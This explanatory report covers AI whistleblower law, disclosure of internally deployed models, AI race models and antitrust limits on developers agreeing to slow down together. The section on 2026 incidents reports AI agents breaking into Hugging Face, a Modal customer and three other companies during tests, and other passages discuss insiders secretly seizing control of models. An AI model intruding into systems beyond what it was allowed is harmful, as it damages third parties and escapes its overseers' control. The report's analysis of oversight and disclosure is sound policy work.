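This conflict between money and speaking out became public in 2024, when Kokotajlo left OpenAI and the company wanted him to promise never to criticise it. He refused, which put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press reported on such agreements.

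In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers the signatories worried about weren't illegal.

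Dropping such agreements doesn't remove the fear of dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said her objections played no part in the firing and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation can discourage other employees from speaking up even when none took place.

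### What the law protects

The United States has no single whistleblower law. A federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if nobody has broken the law, but it doesn't cover employees of AI companies. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts, though New York is an exception (Sayidali et al.).

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report |
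|---|---|---|
| US Whistleblower Protection Act | Most federal civil servants | Illegal acts, waste, or a substantial and specific danger |
| California's SB 53 | AI company staff who assess or manage serious safety risks | A catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 |
| EU whistleblower rules | Workers, including contractors | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |
| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former AI company staff, and contractors | Illegal acts, security weaknesses, or a substantial and specific danger |

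Sayidali and colleagues explain that California's law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An insider who discovers that executives have secretly given themselves unrestricted access to a model would struggle to show that this met the threshold. A bloodless seizure of power might not meet it either. The law may also not cover an engineer who finds the evidence if safety isn't part of their job.

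The EU's rules cover more people, but they protect only reports of lawbreaking. An employee would have to connect a dangerous project to a specific duty in the AI Act or another EU law. Most frontier researchers work in the United States or Britain, so it is unclear how many of them the rules would help.

The proposed American law, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, comes closest to fitting the problem. It would protect people who reasonably believed there was a danger, even if they were wrong, whether they reported it inside or outside the company. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force disputes into private arbitration, where the public might never hear about them.

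Congress still hadn't passed the bill in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed adding almost the same protections to the annual defence bill. In September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take their seats in January 2027.

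Even a good whistleblower law mainly punishes employers after the fact. Back pay awarded two years after a dismissal may reassure the next person considering speaking out, but it comes too late to stop a plan that took six weeks. Insiders need somewhere to go immediately, with staff who understand the technology and can reach someone with the power to act.

### Whether anyone listens in time

An insider may report wrongdoing without stopping it. Frederic Whitehurst, a scientist at the FBI's laboratory, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the lab's unsound methods from 1992 onwards, but the scandal became public only in 1998. Officials described the Tuskegee study openly in medical journals, and people raised ethical questions about it in the mid-1960s, yet it continued until Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Public Health Service, took the story to the press in 1972. Grimes's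 formula assumes that a secret ends once anyone leaks it, but both abuses continued for years after someone had spoken up.

Hagen also argues that even apparent confessions don't always persuade the authorities, partly because there are so many false ones. Exposure can also come after the people responsible have got what they wanted. An AI insider would face both problems. A claim that a company's leaders are planning to seize power sounds like a conspiracy theory, and few outsiders could check the technical details.

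Documents make a warning more believable, but taking them is risky. American law lets people confidentially give trade secrets to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. It doesn't clearly protect someone who reveals the same secrets because a lawful project frightens them.

Governments can act quickly once they are convinced. In June 2026, the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from the public (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). It lifted the controls by the end of the month. But withdrawing a model from the public doesn't stop the company from using it. If the danger comes from people inside the company, withdrawal could leave them with more exclusive access than before.

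Who receives the warning also matters. A report to the president's officials is of little use if the president is part of the plan. Legislators from another party have more reason to investigate, and if they hold a majority they can demand documents and testimony. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and that incoming committee chairs promised to investigate AI companies. But a congressional investigation usually takes months.

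### How the incidents of 2026 became public

*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that month. The agent used two models, one an unreleased prototype. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later and said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test. Reuters then reported that the agent had also broken into the systems of a customer of Modal, another technology company.

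On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during security tests. It blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, but it is hard to know whether OpenAI's prompted it.

In these accounts, the facts came from a victim, the companies themselves and the press, not from a whistleblower. This is partly encouraging, because it shows that outsiders can learn about an unreleased model within days. But the OpenAI agent attacked a company that could detect the intrusion and had good reason to disclose it. If a group used a model to plan a political campaign, design weapons or train a secretly loyal successor, there would be no such victim until much later.

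The companies also had less reason to hide these incidents than they would a deliberate plot, because they could describe the incidents as accidents and Hugging Face had already made its break-in public. Voluntary disclosure therefore works better for revealing mistakes than for exposing deliberate plots.

### Models in use before release

Developers often use a new model internally for months before they release it. Employees may work with a version that has few safeguards, since researchers need to see what the model can do. Members of the public can test only the released version, so they learn about new abilities late.

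The delay before a model's release will matter more if AI speeds up research. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a model three months from release is about 3.5 points ahead of what the public knows. If research ran ten times faster, the same delay would create a gap of 35 points, or two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

Forethought noted in April 2025 that developers had no duty to disclose what their internal models could do. California's SB 53 has since changed this slightly by requiring large developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries aren't public. The company also writes them itself, so people misusing a model might be able to influence what the office reads.

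Federal rules are less demanding. A June 2026 executive order invites developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The review is voluntary, and because it is tied to release, it may not cover a model that a company keeps for itself.

A draft bill in the House of Representatives, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would go further by making the largest developers report critical incidents and undergo independent audits twice a year. But if the audits took place on single days six months apart, a six-week plan that began at a random time would have only a 23 percent chance of overlapping with an audit. Auditors would do better with permanent records of who used a model, for what and with how much computing power, as long as executives couldn't edit them. The bill would also block state laws on AI model development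 for three years, which could weaken California's rules before anyone had tested the federal ones.

Disclosing how a company uses its models reveals much less know-how than disclosing how it trains them. For example, a company could report that 12 people have unrestricted access to its best model, that two of them can approve large computing jobs, and that an outside auditor sees the logs. A competitor would gain little from this, but legislators could see how few people control the model and ask why.

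## What developers learn about each other's progress: racing, collusion and joint restraint

A developer that disclosed who can use its best model would give away little know-how, but it might show rivals how far ahead or behind they are. Knowing a rival's position can change how fast developers work, how much safety testing they do and what they charge, even though it doesn't help them train a model.

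### How developers judge each other's position

Benchmark scores and releases are the easiest evidence of a rival's progress to get, but they leave out unreleased models. Chip orders are more informative about the future. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by *The Information*, a technology news site, that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. A rival can use this figure to estimate how much computing power Anthropic expects to have, but not how that power will be split between training new models and serving customers.

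Developers can also infer rivals' plans from job moves. If a company suddenly hires a dozen robotics researchers, it is probably planning something in robotics. A new recruit may know when their old employer expects to finish its next model, even if they know nothing useful about how it works. Leaked plans, such as the unreleased features in the Claude Code leak, are the most specific evidence, but companies change their plans.

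Developers sometimes have reasons to mislead one another. A company might exaggerate its progress to attract investors, or hide it so that rivals don't speed up. Each developer therefore knows its own position much better than anyone else's.

### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple mathematical model to ask whether such knowledge makes a race more dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is

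capability − safety

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners, since giving up all safety adds only 1 to a team's score.

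Suppose the teams know everyone's capability, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. The runner-up's payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win, where e is the level of enmity between teams. To make overtaking unattractive, the leader has to keep its safety no higher than Δ/e. With full enmity (e = 1) and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety is only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With a gap of 0.8, the chance falls to 20 percent.

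If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful because they will probably win anyway. Weak teams take less care over safety, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level, and none has a special reason to take risks.

The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

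| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In this model, it is always safest for developers to know no one's capability, including their own. Real developers constantly test their own systems, so their practical choice is between knowing only their own capability and knowing their rivals' as well. Knowing everyone's capability is never safer under full enmity, but it can be safer when enmity is lower and skill doesn't matter much.

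With five teams instead of two, the risks in the second row rise to 60, 67 and 67 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. If these models are right, the competition that protects customers from a monopoly also reduces safety.

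But the 2013 model assumes that there is a single prize, that teams choose their safety level once, and that the slightest advantage guarantees victory. The race between AI developers hasn't looked like this so far, since none of their small leads has been decisive.

### When information lowers the risk

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version, two states compete, and the chance that state 1 wins is

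e^(m × score 1) / (e^(m × score 1) + e^(m × score 2))

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and more than 99 percent if m is 50.

Information about a rival has two opposing effects. States compete less if they learn that they are far apart, because the leader can relax and the follower has little to gain from taking risks. If they learn that they are close, they cut safety to get ahead. This second effect is weak when luck plays a large part, because cutting safety hardly improves a state's chances. In an example with high enmity, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

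The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of not knowing a rival's progress. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force thought the Soviets might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and America built its own as fast as it could. In 1961 it discovered that the Soviets had 4, compared with its own 40. By contrast, the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 was public and showed that the two countries' satellite programmes were close. The United States hurried its own programme, had a failed launch in December and succeeded in January.

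These cases fit the theory only loosely. The model predicts that a state with a large, known lead will relax, but America kept building missiles after it learned that it was ahead, and had over 1,000 by 1965. Khrushchev's boast was also false, and false information may do more harm than no information.

The same model gives a less reassuring result if the loser's technology can cause a disaster too. Each state then gains less from being careful, because its rival may cause a disaster anyway. When both technologies matter equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, each invests up to 45 percent less in safety than if only the winner's technology were dangerous. This version seems more realistic for AI, because several developers already run powerful models at the same time.

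The importance of a lead in AI may change over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 physicists had a much better idea, and the American government began to spend heavily. Small leads in AI matter little now, which favours openness about capabilities. If automated research later allowed a slightly better developer to pull far ahead of the others, that openness could become dangerous.

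*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some evidence from a laboratory game in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk of up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Participants' choices depended on what their opponents did and on the fear of falling behind, as well as on their attitude to risk. However, each player's risk affected only that player, whereas an AI disaster could also harm the developer's rivals and everyone else.

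### What Italian firms did when they learned about their rivals

The best test of how real companies respond to rivals' progress comes from firms that mostly use new technology rather than develop it. For *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) added an experiment to the Bank of Italy's 2025 survey of firms. About 3,080 firms estimated what share of similar companies used robots or AI. The researchers then told a random half of them the share from the previous year's survey, a figure that included firms planning to start by the end of 2024. All the firms then forecast their rivals' adoption by 2027 and described their own plans.

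Before receiving any information, firms underestimated their rivals' adoption by an average of 24.6 percentage points, and 93 percent guessed at least 2.5 points too low. The information raised their forecasts of rivals' adoption by 8.1 points and the share planning to use robots from 37.6 to 44.3 percent. For each extra point of adoption that a firm expected from its rivals, its own chance of planning to use robots rose by 0.7 points.

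Firms' plans for AI didn't change significantly, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest increase. The researchers suggest that firms may be more cautious about copying their rivals on AI because many of those rivals are only experimenting with it. Another weakness is that the survey recorded intentions, and a firm that plans to buy a robot may never do so.

A larger follow-up, *Innovation without borders?* by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, did find an effect on planned AI investment. It surveyed 3,316 firms in 12 EU countries. Firms that learned how many similar companies had invested in AI planned to devote 10.1 percent of their investment to AI, compared with 8.3 percent for the rest. Only beliefs about rivals in the same country had a significant effect.

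Firms might respond to a rival's decision because they fear falling behind, or because they take it as a sign that the technology is worth buying. The Italian results were no weaker in concentrated markets, where fear of competitors should matter less, so firms were probably also learning about the technology. In the European study, domestic rivals had a stronger effect in less concentrated markets, which suggests that firms were responding to competition.

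This may not apply to frontier developers. They follow each other's releases closely, so public information is unlikely to surprise them as much as it surprised Italian manufacturers, though news of an unreleased model might. The weak response to foreign rivals probably doesn't carry over, since American and Chinese developers compete for many of the same customers.

### How the same information helps rivals collude

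Competition authorities worry more about rivals agreeing not to race than about rivals racing. To stop one another from cheating, firms that collude on prices need to know what the others are doing.

Suppose two firms each earn $100 million a month by keeping prices high. If one secretly cuts its price, it earns $160 million a month until the other notices. A year-long price war follows, in which each earns $50 million a month. The cheating firm gains an extra $60 million for each month it goes undetected, then loses $600 million in the price war, so cheating is profitable only if it stays hidden for more than ten months. If the firms send each other their sales figures every month, neither has a reason to cheat, because the other would notice within about a month.

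Exchanging information can therefore be illegal even if the firms never agree on a price. In a 1969 case about cardboard boxes, the US Supreme Court ruled against manufacturers that had told each other, on request, what they were charging particular customers. Firms can still study rivals' products and public announcements on their own.

The table is a rough guide to how American and European competition law treats different exchanges of information. The treatment depends heavily on the details of each exchange, and sharing is riskier in markets with fewer firms.

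| What rivals share | Usual position |
|---|---|
| Published benchmark scores and finished products | Lawful |
| Signs of fraud or hacking | Usually lawful if limited to what defence requires |
| Methods for safety testing | Usually lawful, but doubtful if the group uses them to delay a rival's product |
| Old sales figures that a third party has combined | Often lawful, but riskier if each firm can work out the others' figures |
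| Future prices, capacity or release dates | Doubtful, and often illegal |
| A joint promise to slow development | Doubtful without a legal exemption |

Agreements to restrain technology can also be illegal. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler on the size of the tanks that hold a fluid for cleaning diesel exhaust. This let the carmakers avoid competing to clean it better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) brings the case into the debate about AI. AI developers say they would be holding back a danger rather than a public benefit, but both kinds of agreement limit technical competition.

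American courts are also reluctant to let competitors limit competition on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly designed buildings.

### Sharing data on distillation

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that they were using it to detect unauthorised distillation. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment.

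The article compares this to cybersecurity, where firms routinely share data about attacks. American competition authorities said in 2014 that such sharing was unlikely to break the law if firms designed it properly. One developer can tell another that a group of accounts uses the same stolen payment card without revealing anything about its own prices or plans. Exchanging lists of large customers, or agreeing on which customers to refuse, would be much riskier.

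Even a lawful exchange of information can strengthen the leading companies. Blocking distillation protects the prices of all three, while small developers outside the Forum get no such help against copying.

### The proposals to slow down together

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development of the most capable AI so that safety research could catch up. His plan starts with independent evaluators inside each company, with access much like an employee's, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. He also wanted the companies to coordinate, and asked for an antitrust waiver so they could discuss joint limits. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*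 (2026).

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies, accusing them of agreeing to slow down and so making subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Their case looks weak if it rests on the public statements alone, because a company can approve of an idea without accepting a particular limit. Private talks about how long to delay the next models would be much stronger evidence.

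### Why joint restraint needs visibility

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether companies could restrain themselves without government help. In their economic model, two firms choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is a fraction of the firms' top speed. If AI gets ahead of safety, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

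Racing together increases both firms' profits at a rate of α − β, where α is the benefit of a firm's own progress and β is the harm from its rival's. If they instead keep pace with safety research, profits grow more slowly but there is no risk. Both firms do better by pacing if the yearly risk from racing is above

(1 − g) × (α − β)

For example, if racing increases profits by 10 percent a year and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, pacing is better when the risk is above about 5 percent a year.

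This doesn't guarantee that the firms will pace, because each would like to get ahead of the other. When the risk is low, they race. At intermediate levels of risk, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. When the risk is high enough, only pacing is stable.

Firms find it harder to sustain a slower pace for safety when rivals can hide their progress. Suppose one firm secretly moves at top speed while the other moves at half that speed so that safety research can keep up. If the second firm notices after three months, the first is ahead by six weeks' work at top speed. If it notices after a year, the lead is six months' work. Slow detection therefore undermines a safety agreement in the same way it undermines a price-fixing cartel.

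This helps explain why the earlier race models lead to such different conclusions about information. In those models, a team that finds a rival close behind can only respond by taking more risk. In a continuing relationship, it can also respond by slowing down for as long as the rival does. To do that, it needs to know whether the rival is keeping its promise, which is different from knowing exactly how capable the rival's best model is.

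Rivals have agreed to this sort of inspection before. *Who Can Say No?* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union allowed each other's inspectors onto their missile sites in 1987. AI would be harder to inspect, because a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

### Whether restraint would protect the leaders

Developers could also profit from a slowdown for reasons unrelated to safety. In the earlier example of a $100 billion market, three developers each earned $11.1 billion after running costs and spent $10 billion developing models. If all three agreed to halve that spending, and customers kept buying as before, each firm's annual profit would rise from $1.1 billion to $6.1 billion, while customers would wait longer for better models. A developer's enthusiasm for a joint slowdown is therefore poor evidence that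 the slowdown is necessary.

If the leading developers slowed down alone, open models would soon catch up, so the leaders would want the same limits to apply to everyone. Mandatory tests for every new model, like costly security rules, would be hardest on small companies and help keep the current leaders ahead.

Safety cooperation can also affect who gets access to the best models. Project Glasswing is a group that gave Anthropic's partners exclusive use of Mythos Preview, so companies outside it had to compete without the model. An analysis in ProMarket argued that Project Glasswing could break American competition law, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article by aicentral.

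### Where competition authorities stand

American companies have had no general federal guidance on working with competitors since December 2024, when the authorities withdrew the old guidelines. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to aicentral. Under an existing law on joint research, courts must weigh a project's benefits against its harms, and companies that notify the government in advance face lower damages. The law firm Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial for a pacing agreement, because the companies would be restricting research instead of sharing it.

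AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the Trump administration had dismissed the request in those terms by early October. Hanley and Rao (2026) similarly call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they think there is a proper way to hold safety talks.

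Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body would face less antitrust risk if it published tests that any company could use than if its members decided together when a model was ready for sale.

Independent evaluators could provide much of the visibility that joint restraint needs without revealing commercial secrets such as test scores, release dates or spare capacity to rivals. They could check each developer's training runs and report only whether the developer had stayed within a published limit. Rivals would then learn of a breach quickly but not how close the race was. The evaluators would have to keep each company's information from the others, because competition law also forbids rivals to collude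 through a go-between.

This would make exchanging information safer, but it wouldn't legalize an agreement to slow down. Even if the authorities promised not to prosecute, customers could sue, so the companies would probably need an exemption from Congress. A developer that sets its own limit and lets evaluators report on it needs no exemption, but it can't be sure its rivals will do the same.
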